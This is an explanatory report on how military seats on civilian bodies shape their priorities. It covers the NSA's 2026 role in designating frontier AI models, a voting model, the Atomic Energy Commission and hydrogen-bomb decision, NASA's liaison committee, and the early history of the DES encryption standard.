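# Military participation in civilian AI governance bodies and its effects on priorities

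## What a military seat on a civilian body is, and how it can change decisions

Since June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence and code-making agency, has decided which artificial intelligence models the government treats as "covered frontier models". These are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and have hacking abilities beyond a classified threshold. The director's power comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2.

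The NSA is part of the Defense Department, while the models are commercial products that civilians use every day. Governments have long given their armed forces a formal role in decisions about civilian matters. American defense officials have held such roles in atomic energy, encryption, export control and the radio spectrum, and the practice has now spread to AI. Supporters cite the military's knowledge, while critics worry about its secrecy and about which dangers it puts first.

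A civilian body is a public body whose legal purpose is not defense, such as a standards institute or a communications regulator. A military seat is any formal role in such a body for a defense ministry, an armed force or a defense agency. The person in the seat can be a general or a civilian official, as long as they answer to one of those organizations.

By that test, the NSA's role is a military seat, because under the order its director acts for the Secretary of War, the executive branch's current title for the defense secretary. (The department took "Department of War" as a secondary name in September 2025, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress.) The Director of National Intelligence, by contrast, is outside the Defense Department but oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. Congress gave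 that director a large share of authority over the agencies' budgets and staff, but *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi 2012) notes that the director still had to coordinate with the Pentagon's own intelligence units.

The difference affects how one counts seats. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), in October 2026 Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a White House task force on AI, with the defense secretary as a member. The defense secretary's seat counts as military, but Clayton's does not.

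### The forms a seat can take

Seats differ in how much power they carry. From weakest to strongest, the main forms are:

- observer: a defense representative attends and listens, with no right to an answer;
- consultation: the body must hear the military's view before it acts, and may then disregard it;
- appeal right: a defense official who loses the argument may take it to a higher official, as far up as the head of government;
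- vote: the defense representative counts as one member among several;
- concurrence: the body may not act unless the military agrees, which amounts to a veto;
- designation authority: a defense agency decides alone which things fall under a rule.

Freeman and Rossi surveyed the ways Congress makes American agencies deal with one another and found several grades of consultation. The Environmental Protection Agency "may consult" other agencies before it registers a pesticide, but it doesn't have to. Before it writes pesticide rules, however, it must ask the Secretaries of Agriculture and of Health for their opinions, and if they reply in writing within thirty days, it must publish their comments with its response. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses hydropower dams, has a stricter duty. It may reject another agency's recommendation only if it believes that following it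 would conflict with its legal duties, and it must publish the findings behind the refusal. Freeman and Rossi observe that this sort of duty can turn one agency's decision into something like a negotiation among several.

The same energy commission also needs the Defense Secretary's concurrence before it authorizes a liquefied natural gas facility that would affect military training. This gives the military an absolute veto, but only over a narrow set of decisions.

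Designation authority looks milder because the agency that sets the boundary takes no part in the decisions that follow. Nuclear waste law has a similar civilian arrangement. The Environmental Protection Agency sets the limits on radioactive releases from waste repositories, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its licensing power but may not license a repository on terms inconsistent with those limits. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director sets the boundary after consulting civilian officials, which reverses the usual arrangement in which civilian officials decide and defense agencies are consulted.

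A seat can carry more power than its formal rank suggests. The Endangered Species Act obliges federal agencies only to consult the government's wildlife agencies, but an agency that disregards their advice risks penalties and defeat in court, so the consultation can work as a veto. Freeman and Rossi borrow a distinction from another legal scholar, Eric Biber, between an agency that lobbies another agency and one that regulates it. The wildlife agencies have moved from lobbying to regulating without any change in their formal title. Similarly, a right to appeal can matter more than a vote if the official who decides the appeal usually sides with the military.

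A military without a seat on a civilian body can still influence it. Officials call one another, copy one another's practices and reach unwritten understandings. Freeman and Rossi mention a group of career officials from several departments who met over lunch for twenty-five years to trade information and agree on common approaches. Freeman and Rossi treat such informal contact as the baseline for judging any formal arrangement, and add that outsiders find it hard to identify or evaluate.

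### What a seat can change

A military seat can affect a civilian body's agenda, its secrecy rules, and its treatment of dual-use capabilities. The agenda determines which risks get staff, money and attention. A testing office that assigns its engineers to study hacking will have fewer people to study discrimination or fraud. Secrecy rules determine what the body may publish and whom it may tell. Dual-use capabilities have civilian uses as well as military or harmful ones, and officials can restrict such a capability, share it, or exploit it themselves.

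An episode from late 2026 shows how those choices arise. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian testing unit in the Commerce Department, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration chose restriction when it asked the companies to pause the work, and the NSA later chose sharing when it published a warning and guidance on upgrading encryption. Exploitation was also an option because the NSA breaks codes itself, though VandeHei reports none.

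### A worked example

A simple numerical example shows why the form of a seat matters. Suppose five agency heads must decide how much a civilian body publishes about the AI models it tests, on a scale from 0 (all secret) to 10 (all public). The four civilians want 9, 8, 7 and 6, and the defense representative wants 2. Each prefers the option closer to their own number and accepts a change when two options are equally close. The "starting point" is the policy that stays in force if they agree on nothing.

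| Role of the defense representative | Starting point | How the result comes about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote in five, majority rule | Any | In order, the wishes are 2, 6, 7, 8, 9, and the middle one wins | 7 |
| Veto | 1 | The present policy is 1 point from 2, so defense accepts anything up to 3; the civilians all want as much as they can get | 3 |
| Veto | 5 | Defense refuses any rise above 5, and no civilian wants a fall | 5 |
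| Sole decision | Any | Defense picks its own number | 2 |
| Classified briefing, no vote | Any | The briefing lowers each civilian wish by 3, to 6, 5, 4 and 3; the middle lies between 4 and 5 | 4.5 |
| Classified briefing and one vote | Any | The wishes are now 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 |
| Sole right to draft, majority approval | 10 | The member at 7 accepts anything down to 4, and with the members at 6 and 2 makes a majority | 4 |

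The vote has very little effect. Without a defense representative, the four civilians would settle between 7 and 8, say at 7.5, and the added vote lowers that to 7. The briefing gives defense no formal power, but it moves the civilians three points.

The two veto rows differ only in the policy already in place. The political scientist George Tsebelis built a general theory around this dependence on the status quo. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as any actor whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. A veto holder can keep a secret policy secret but can do almost nothing with the veto against an open one. If the starting point were 10, the civilians would move to 7, and the defense representative, who prefers 7 to 10, would let them. The effect of a military veto therefore depends on which policy applies when the members can't agree.

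The last row draws on *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, by the economists Romer and Rosenthal (1978). They started from the textbook result that the middle voter gets his or her way under majority rule, then asked what happens if only one party can make proposals and the voters can only accept or reject each one. They found that the proposer gains more when the fallback is worse for the voters. In the example, a fallback of 10 lets defense win approval for 4. With a fallback of 8 the best it can get is 6, and with a fallback of 7 it can move nothing. Their real-world case was Oregon, where school boards needed voters' approval for budgets above a legal limit that depended on what the district had spent in 1916. They also noted that a proposer such as a school superintendent may sincerely believe in the value of the service, and the same may be true of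 a defense official who drafts a disclosure rule.

The model leaves out a good deal. It uses a single scale, while real officials trade across issues, and a defense ministry might accept more publication in return for early access to AI models. It has only one round, but people who must meet again next month behave differently. It ignores a president's power to overrule everyone at the table. It also gives the same result whether the briefing is true or exaggerated, so it doesn't distinguish informing the civilians from manipulating them.

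The model's main simplification is to assume that defense has a single preference, for secrecy. In practice, Pentagon officials disagree. The NSA's deputy director said in August 2026 that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Yet the Pentagon's Emil Michael is among the administration officials wary of new regulation and of any slowdown in model development, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). In Curi's account, the officials who pressed behind the scenes for some oversight were civilians, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. A defense representative on a civilian body may therefore push for fewer restrictions on companies as well as more secrecy.

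### The case for a seat

The best theoretical case for handing power to an expert minority comes from the study of legislatures. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, tried to explain why a parliament would agree to a rule that forbids it to amend a committee's bill. In their model, nobody knows at first what a policy will lead to. The committee can spend resources to find out, and it alone then has the answer. If the full chamber can rewrite the bill at will, the committee gains little from investigating and often does not do it, or it words its proposals so that others can infer only part of what it has learned. If the chamber gives up the power to amend, the committee has more reason to investigate and the chamber can infer more from its proposals, so the chamber gets a better-informed policy in exchange for some control.

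Applied to defense, the argument is that an agency will share its knowledge more readily when doing so gives it influence. This holds only if learning is not too burdensome and the two sides' preferences are not too far apart. In the worked example they are far apart, with five points out of ten between the defense wish and the median. Gilligan and Krehbiel's chamber also chooses the restrictive rule by majority and can drop it by majority, whereas a civilian body cannot vote to remove a military seat created by a statute or a presidential order.

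The NSA has much to offer. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis, but names no source for "only". Tens of thousands of soldiers, civilians and contractors work at its headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, and some of their best tools have long been highly classified. The civilian Commerce Department is also involved, since the companies reported their encryption results to its testing unit as well, and Curi says it manages the government's voluntary reviews of new models. Still, spies and code-breakers learn what foreign hackers can do in ways that a standards institute cannot match, and this threat information is probably the strongest reason to include them.

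Funding strengthens the argument for involving defense agencies. The Congressional Research Service notes that Executive Order 14409 relies on existing appropriations, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse it must set up. Civilian agencies often receive a task without the means to do it, while a defense agency that already has the staff can start at once. The reasoning is somewhat circular, since expertise builds up where money was spent earlier. It supports a larger budget for the civilian institute as much as it supports consulting the NSA today.

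A body in which one agency decides can act faster than one in which five must agree. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its encryption warning sooner than even the companies had expected. But by the same account, private talks had been going on since the summer and the secret had been kept for months, so people outside the talks had a long wait for the warning.

Freeman and Rossi give a more general defense of shared authority. When several agencies work on the same problem, each brings its own expertise, one can catch what another misses, and they may compete in useful ways. Shared authority may also make it harder for an industry to capture its regulator. These gains depend on agencies actually sharing authority, so they weaken toward the top of the ladder of seats, where a single agency can block the others or act without them.

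### The case against

The oldest complaint about military seats is that an agency charged with winning wars will judge risks by that standard, even on a body with another purpose. Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that the push for military adoption of AI, which its promoters justify by an arms race with China, lowers the safety thresholds that apply to the technology. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later founded much of modern risk analysis. Starr distinguished societal risk, the chance of one event with many deaths, from individual risk, the yearly chance that a given person dies. He thought military organizations and autocracies rely heavily on the societal measure because they aim to preserve the regime, while democracies use both.

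If Starr was right, a military seat could shift a civilian body's agenda without anyone acting in bad faith. A defense official would rank one catastrophic cyberattack above a great many small injuries, and staff would follow that ranking. The evidence is indirect, because Khlaaf and Myers West focus mainly on AI companies and AI safety organizations, and write more about military uses of AI than about seats on civilian bodies. Starr's own career also complicates the point, since he helped build the atomic bomb but later proposed a risk ceiling for civilian nuclear power tied to the ordinary risks of living.

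Secrecy is the complaint most specific to the military. Outsiders can usually find an agency's errors if they can read its reasoning. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected in June 2026 that the NSA labels models "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). Gilligan and Krehbiel's bargain depends on the larger body's ability to infer something from what the experts propose. Members without a clearance can infer much less, and the public less still. Freeman and Rossi note that Congress sometimes splits functions to keep decisions independent. In workplace safety, one agency writes and enforces the standards, while a separate commission hears employers who dispute a violation. A defense agency that designs the test, sets the pass mark and keeps both secret leaves no room for a separate body to hear disputes.

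Securitization means recasting an issue as a security threat, and the objection based on it concerns the language used to do so. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, the political scientist Ole Wæver treats "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as a promise does. When a state's representative calls a development a security problem, the state claims a special right to use whatever means it needs to block it. Wæver warned that power holders can always try to use this device to gain control over an issue, and compared opposing them to a game in which the opponent may change the rules at any time. With Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde, he extended the idea beyond military affairs in *Security* (1998).

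Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an explainer on securitization theory, describes three stages an issue can pass through. At first it lies outside politics. Then it becomes political, and officials handle it through normal procedures, with public debate. Once securitized, it is treated as an urgent threat to survival and is handled outside those procedures. A military seat can speed up this last step, because defense officials are the people others expect to speak about threats.

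Securitization theory does not show that a given threat is false. Wæver holds that something is a security problem when elites declare it one, which leaves open whether they had good reason to. Almost anyone would see an AI model that could break the encryption that banks and governments rely on as a threat to the political order. So a critic who objects that an issue has been securitized still has to show that ordinary procedures would have handled it.

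Together, these arguments do not support a general verdict on military seats, and scholars of shared authority do not offer one. Biber (2012), replying to Freeman and Rossi, called decision-making by several agencies a fundamental problem because the question of how to balance lumping decisions together against splitting them up will always remain. The answer depends on the field, the form of the seat and the policy already in force.

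### The problem of cause

Civilian bodies seldom gain military seats in quiet times, so a change that follows a new seat may have another cause. In normal circumstances, congressional committees guard their jurisdiction, and agencies and their supporters resist reorganization. An emergency lowers that resistance. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of September 11, 2001, in the largest government reorganization in fifty years, and Freeman and Rossi judge that the merger seemed politically possible only because of the sense of national emergency. An emergency also makes civilian officials more cautious about what they publish, whether or not a defense representative is present. If a body publishes half as much in the year after it gains a military seat, the emergency may therefore explain some or all of the drop.

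The worked example shows how large the error can be. With four civilians and no defense seat, the result is 7.5. If a crisis then frightens each civilian into wanting 3 points less openness, and the government adds a defense representative with one vote in the same month, the result falls to 4. The crisis alone would have lowered it to 4.5, so the seat accounts for half a point of the 3.5-point fall. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole fall to the seat.

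Recent American AI policy also makes it hard to tell whether a military seat changed priorities. The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift of federal attention from AI safety, such as building human values into models, toward AI security, such as protection against cyberattack. Executive Order 14409 continued the shift. But Trump had rescinded the earlier order, which emphasized safety, on January 20, 2025, more than sixteen months before the NSA received its new power. Even the agreements under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The political leadership may have wanted both the new priorities and the military seat, in which case neither caused the other.

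One seat can also influence who fills a later one. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly played a role in Trump's choice of Clayton to lead the task force. If so, a study of the task force alone would miss the influence of the earlier seat.

Several kinds of evidence are better than a simple comparison of years for judging a seat's effect. Dates help, because a change that came before the seat cannot be its effect. Researchers can also compare decisions within one body. The energy commission needs the Defense Secretary's agreement for gas facilities that affect military training but not for others, so a researcher could compare how the two groups fare, allowing for other differences between sites near training ranges and the rest. If a seat is removed and the old priorities return, that suggests the seat had influenced them. The most useful evidence is papers that record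 what the civilian officials had decided before the defense representative spoke and what they decided afterwards, but many of these papers are still classified for recent cases.

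## Atomic energy and space, 1945 to 1960

Historians have many of the relevant papers for the early years of atomic energy. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972) covers the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the Army's bomb project, from January 1947 to November 1952. Hewlett and Duncan wrote it as the Commission's official history and had access to its classified files. *Hewlett and Duncan 1969*, a guide to the literature from The President and the Bomb, treats their work as a "first draft" that Commission officials could modify. Hewlett and Duncan report that the Commission required no changes except to protect classified information. But those cuts removed the numbers from the debates over how many weapons the military needed, and those numbers would be the most useful for studying military influence.

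### A civilian commission with a military committee

In October 1945 the War Department's plan for peacetime atomic energy reached Congress as the May-Johnson bill. It provided for a part-time commission and a powerful administrator, and allowed serving officers to fill those posts. Many scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against the bill because they feared military control of peacetime research. Truman withdrew his support and the bill died. In December Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a rival bill that gave the program to a full-time civilian commission.

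The bill that passed was less civilian than the one McMahon introduced. *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data, lists two large changes that a Senate committee made in April 1946. One created the Military Liaison Committee, which gave the armed forces an official position in the Commission's affairs, and the other added a severe secrecy rule. Truman signed the bill on August 1.

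The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* let the Secretaries of War and the Navy send as many representatives to the liaison committee as they chose. The Commission had to consult the committee on all atomic matters that the committee "deems to relate to military applications", so the committee decided which matters required consultation. The Act specifically included making, using and storing bombs, allocating fissionable material for military research, and controlling information about weapons.

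The Commission also had to keep the committee fully informed, and the committee had to keep the Commission fully informed about the two departments' atomic work. The committee had no vote, but it could complain to the two secretaries if it thought that something the Commission did, planned or failed to do harmed the departments' responsibilities. Either secretary could then take the matter to the President, whose decision was final. Congress later gave the committee a chairman whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent.

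Other parts of the Act also favored defense. The director of the Commission's Division of Military Application had to be a member of the armed forces and could remain a commissioned officer while he served. The President decided at least once a year how much fissionable material to produce, and could order the Commission to hand weapons over to the armed forces. Congress had also ranked defense first before the liaison committee met. The Act's opening section listed welfare, living standards, competition and peace among the goals of atomic policy, but made them all subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security".

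### Restricted Data

The secrecy rule added to the bill that April covered "restricted data". The Act defined this as all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using such material to generate power, except data that the Commission decided it could safely publish. Under what lawyers call the "born secret" doctrine, atomic information was secret from the moment it existed, whoever produced it, until the Commission released it. Other information ordinarily became secret only when an official classified it.

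The rule could apply to people who had never worked for the government. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021), a review of Wellerstein's book on the subject, calls the policy "constitutionally questionable" and notes that the government last classified privately generated nuclear information in 2001. Someone who passed on restricted data to injure the United States could face death if a jury recommended it, and someone who passed it on with only reason to believe that it would help a foreign nation faced up to ten years in prison.

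The definition covered power generation as well as bombs, so a civilian engineer designing an electricity plant worked with secret data. The Act also barred the Commission from exchanging information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

The liaison committee cannot have caused the rule controlling atomic information, because the same Senate committee produced both in the same month. McMahon's first draft had a section on the "dissemination" of information, which the senators changed to one on its "control". News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while they were working on the bill. Elected civilians enacted the rule and gave a civilian agency the power to relax it.

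Civilian politicians also defended secrecy afterwards. In January 1949 the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, presented a 152-page unclassified report on its work. According to Hewlett and Duncan, Senator Tom Connally asked why the Commission had to "go out and blah, blah all over the country about these bombs". Senator Millard Tydings objected to a photograph of a model of a particle accelerator and suggested that the Commission clear future reports with the CIA and the military. Lilienthal then showed Congress that many of the photographs had already been published, some of them under the Army's wartime project. McMahon wondered whether the government could publish the number of bombs it had, but Truman ruled that out.

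The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* replaced the 1946 law and kept the liaison committee. It allowed private companies to own reactors under license, which required the Commission to share more of its data with industry. It also required the Commission and the Defense Department to agree before either could publish data mainly about the military use of atomic weapons, with the President settling any disagreement. This gave the department something close to a veto over the release of such data, where previously the Commission had only had to consult it.

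### Where the money and the reactors went

In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission inherited what Hewlett and Duncan call little more than the remnants of the wartime bomb project. They found one main theme in the documents from the next six years, an "inexorable shift" from hopes for the peaceful atom to the production of weapons. Civilians accepted the military priority early. In the Commission's first months, its General Advisory Committee of nine scientists and engineers from civilian life discussed what the laboratories should work on, and the physicist Enrico Fermi supported putting weapons first.

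The liaison committee's influence on spending is easiest to trace at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, where the committee asked for the waterworks that a new production reactor needed. In September 1949 Lilienthal told Congress that the waterworks might cost $30 million and a new uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, $350 million. Truman approved the expansion program on October 19. Its central premise, that a large increase in weapons production would serve national security, came from the Defense Department alone. When the Commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, presented the draft to the commissioners, he pointed out that neither the State Department nor the Commission's own staff had seen evidence for that premise.

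Defense Secretary Louis Johnson would not let the Commission check the premise. He regarded the Commission as the "producer" of weapons and the military as the "consumer", and held that a producer should not decide what the consumer needs. Lilienthal disliked the arrangement, but on October 5 he agreed to send the report to the President as the best the Commission could do.

Reactor work also shifted toward military uses. General Electric had been developing a reactor for the Commission that would generate power and breed new fuel, but the project ran into growing trouble, and in 1950 the company turned to a submarine reactor. The Commission hired the chemical company Du Pont to build reactors at Savannah River, South Carolina, that would make material for weapons. Civilian power research continued, and a small experimental breeder reactor produced electricity in 1951.

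The main obstacle to civilian nuclear power was the 1946 Act, not the liaison committee. Under the Act, the Commission owned all fissionable material and all plants able to make enough of it for a bomb. Before licensing any commercial use, the Commission had to report to the President, who passed the report to Congress, and then wait until Congress had been in session for ninety days. Companies had little reason to invest in atomic electricity until the 1954 Act changed these terms.

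Officials also disagreed about whether weapons were getting too much or too little. William Borden, the staff director of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, complained in September 1949 that nuclear weapons had received no more than one-thirtieth of the military budget since the war. General Kenneth Nichols, a member of the liaison committee, had told the Joint Committee in March that the Commission was producing fissionable material well but developing reactors far too slowly. He also said he personally wanted the armed services represented directly on the Commission.

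### The hydrogen bomb

The decision to develop a hydrogen bomb is the best-documented test of the liaison committee's influence. The bomb, which officials called the "Super", would fuse light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones, and its explosive power had no theoretical upper limit. In November 1949 the Commission told Truman that it ordinarily decided on new weapons itself after consulting the Defense Department, but it thought the Super too far-reaching for that procedure (report printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*).

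The debate began when the United States detected a Soviet atomic test, which Truman announced on September 23, 1949. According to Hewlett and Duncan, the liaison committee's service representatives responded on September 28 by telling the Commission that the existing expansion plan was a sound answer to the Soviet threat, not by asking for a new kind of bomb. Nichols saw little advantage in moving up the next weapon test, planned for early 1951.

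Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, made the first push. On September 30 he showed two colleagues a memorandum that called for a "quantum jump" in weapons. Five days later he raised the Super over lunch with Admiral Sidney Souers, the executive secretary of the National Security Council. Souers found that Truman seemed to know nothing about the idea but wanted to hear more soon. Meanwhile the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez flew from California to Washington, stopping at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, where Edward Teller had long wanted to build the Super.

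The Super's supporters now turned to the liaison committee. On October 9 Lawrence and Alvarez put their case to its new chairman, Robert LeBaron, a chemical engineer who was also Secretary Johnson's deputy for atomic energy. The next day they had lunch with McMahon, who now chaired the Joint Committee. Lawrence later asked Nichols to help start a formal request for the weapon inside the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The military was therefore responding to scientists who hoped to build the bomb and wanted the military to request it.

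The General Advisory Committee met on October 29 and 30, 1949, under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Before reaching a conclusion, its members heard from General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and from the chairman of the liaison committee. Bradley thought the hydrogen bomb's main advantage would be psychological. The eight members present advised against a high-priority program. They gave an all-out effort a better than even chance of success within five years, but noted that basic theory was still incomplete and that the bomb might need large amounts of tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

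They also asked whether anyone should build the Super. Six wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally and signed a statement calling it "a weapon of genocide." Fermi and Isidor Rabi preferred to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. The civilians heard the military briefing and still advised against the weapon, whereas in the earlier worked example such a briefing swayed every civilian.

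On November 9, commissioners Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth recommended against developing the Super at that time. Commissioners Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about international control, and to develop it if that failed. Strauss had observed a few days earlier that the Commission did not know whether the military wanted the weapon.

On November 18, Truman gave the question to a committee of Lilienthal, Secretary Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson. Bradley soon wrote to Johnson with the Joint Chiefs' position that Soviet possession of the Super without American possession would be "intolerable". McMahon had already sent the President a 5,000-word letter in favor of the bomb, and had generally agreed with LeBaron when they met at Los Alamos on November 15. Hewlett and Duncan's account of these months includes the heading "the military-Congressional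 alliance".

The liaison arrangement did not produce an estimate of the Super's military value. Paul Fine, a physicist on the Commission's staff, tried to supply one. He calculated that even test quantities of tritium might require new reactors costing $150 million, and that these would consume uranium otherwise available for fission bombs. He also found that unless the new bombs were very large, they would destroy scarcely more area than fission bombs made with the same materials. Defense officials on the joint working group, which LeBaron represented, still said they did not know what the Super would be worth. The 1946 Act had required both sides to keep each other informed, but Smyth and John Manley, the advisory committee's secretary, noted that the military had complete access to the Commission's technical information and gave almost none of its own estimates in return.

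On December 22 Johnson and LeBaron told Lilienthal and Acheson that the decision was a technical matter with no necessary link to broader questions. Lilienthal replied that the whole course of mankind depended on it. The Joint Chiefs wrote another report in January, which the General Advisory Committee was not allowed to see. On January 31, 1950, Truman ordered the Commission to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. The Commission detonated the first thermonuclear device in November 1952.

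The liaison committee never had to use its right of appeal, because the Commission sent the question to the President. Without the committee, Truman would still have heard from Johnson and Bradley, and Strauss, McMahon and Teller would still have pressed for the bomb. The committee's members probably sped up the campaign by giving scientists direct access to the Pentagon, but the evidence does not suggest that they decided the outcome.

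### A weaker committee for space

Eight years later Congress used a similar design for space. According to the chronology entry *Eisenhower proposed the establishment of NASA*, the President's 1958 message called for the new civilian agency to run the civilian space program and do research the Defense Department required, while mainly military projects would stay with Defense. The Space Act that followed set up a Civilian-Military Liaison Committee, which has its own section in NASA's first report. Defense and NASA had to consult and inform each other through this committee. It had no vote over NASA's program, but the Defense Secretary and NASA's administrator could each take a dispute to the President.

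The committee mattered little because the people with authority dealt with each other directly. On November 20, 1958, NASA's administrator, Keith Glennan, and the head of the Pentagon's research agency, Roy Johnson, signed their own agreement on a program for a manned orbital vehicle. *Exploring the Unknown*, a collection of NASA documents, reprints it. The Air Force and NASA's predecessor had already made a direct agreement in May 1958, which put the flight tests of another vehicle under a joint committee with an Air Force chairman.

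In 1960 NASA and the Pentagon created the Aeronautics and Astronautics Coordinating Board, led by senior officials from both. These officials had the authority to carry out what they agreed on, whereas members of the liaison committee had to persuade someone else. A space science group with five members from each side became one of the board's panels and exchanged detailed information on civilian and military projects. Military influence on NASA continued after the liaison committee faded because the board was a more practical way to exert it.

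### Why the two committees carried different weight

Both laws allowed a dispute to go to the President, so the legal powers were too similar to explain the difference. An appeal also did not guarantee that the military would win. The liaison committee proposed in 1947 that the military take custody of atomic weapons, and the dispute reached Truman in 1948. He left the weapons with the Commission. A year later he told Lilienthal that he wanted a new chairman who would not let the military or the Joint Committee run away with the project.

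The atomic committee had more weight because the Defense Department was the only customer for the Commission's most expensive product. The Commission was also the department's only legal source of atomic bombs, so the military had to influence it. In space, the department had its own rockets and satellite projects and could pursue work that NASA declined to do.

Budgets reinforced the difference. When Defense wanted more bombs, the Commission had to pay for the plants from its own appropriation. In October 1949, after Truman declined to ask Congress for extra money that session, the commissioners worried that they would have to meet a military requirement without the funds. Johnson opposed any arrangement that would require his department to certify the need for new Commission plants. A department that neither pays for what it requests nor has to justify it tends to request too much. Defense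 had to fund its own space projects, so each one competed with other things the Pentagon wanted.

A skeptic could argue that the Cold War would have made weapons the priority whatever committee Congress had created. A lot of evidence supports this view. Congress itself set the Act's paramount objective, Fermi and other civilians supported weapons work, and the Soviet test changed minds in Washington within a week. The custody dispute also supports it. The liaison committee had the same legal powers in 1951 as in 1948, and Truman was still President, but he transferred complete weapons to the military after war broke out in Korea and China intervened. The war explains his change of mind much better than the liaison committee does.

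But NASA also developed during the Cold War, and its liaison committee had little effect, so tension with the Soviet Union did not by itself make a military seat powerful. The comparison is imperfect because NASA did not make weapons. Still, the Cold War explains the direction of the Commission's program better than how the Commission made its choices. The Soviet threat did not require the Defense Department to withhold its estimates from an agency whose officials held clearances and already knew how to build the bombs. If the commissioners had seen the estimates in 1949, they would probably have expanded production anyway, since Lilienthal himself accepted the plans for new plants. But they could have asked how many bombs the country needed, and whether the Super was worth the ordinary bombs it would displace.

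The atomic liaison committee outlasted the Commission, which Congress abolished in the 1970s. In 1986, Congress replaced the committee with the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Defense and Energy Departments.

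## The NSA and civilian encryption, 1973 to 1988

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits (ones and zeros) that controls how the scrambling method, or algorithm, treats each message. The algorithm can be public as long as the key stays secret. An outsider can still try every possible key, which cryptographers call a brute-force search, and no other attack on a well-designed algorithm is faster. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so the length of the key determines how long the search takes.

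Until the 1970s, knowledge of encryption belonged largely to the NSA, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The agency protects the American government's communications and reads foreign ones, so strong encryption helps with the first task and hinders the second. Both tasks influenced the first civilian encryption standard.

### The call for a civilian standard

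The Brooks Act of 1965 gave the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the job of setting computer standards for the federal government. In the early 1970s the Bureau decided that agencies needed a common way to protect unclassified data. Ruth Davis, who ran its computer institute, asked the NSA to help evaluate any algorithm the Bureau might propose. No law gave the NSA a vote, a veto or a right to comment, and it took part because Davis, a civilian official, invited it.

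The Bureau asked the public for algorithms in May 1973, and none of the responses met its criteria. It asked again in August 1974, and IBM submitted a design that grew out of its work for banks. The Bureau published the design for comment in March 1975 and issued it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES.

The NSA was more closely involved in the project than its informal role suggests. According to NIST's own history, *Data Encryption Standard*, the Bureau hired Dennis Branstad from the NSA in 1973 to lead the work, and Miles Smid, also from the NSA, joined in 1977. The NSA also gave Walter Tuchman, the leader of IBM's team, a security clearance and worked with him on the design. Few people outside the military and intelligence agencies understood encryption, so the Bureau had almost nobody else who could check the NSA's advice.

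The NSA influenced both the substitution tables and the key length of DES. The cipher encrypts a message 64 bits at a time, in sixteen rounds of mixing. In each round, eight small tables each replace six bits with four. The tables are the only part of DES that linear equations cannot describe, so the cipher's strength depends on them.

### The shorter key

IBM's design had a 64-bit key. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), writing in Stanford University's magazine and drawing on a declassified NSA history, reports that the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut it to 48 bits, and that the two compromised on 56. Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, later said the agency had wanted encryption that would protect people and companies from competitors, but not from a country with the skill and determination to break codes.

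A 56-bit key has 2 to the 56th power possible values, or about 72 quadrillion. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford estimated that a machine that could try them all in about a day would cost $20 million. Their first estimate had been $650 million and a week, as Diffie recalled in his *Foreword to Cracking DES* (1998). A million chips, each testing a million keys a second, would try every key in about 20 hours and find the right one in about 10 hours on average.

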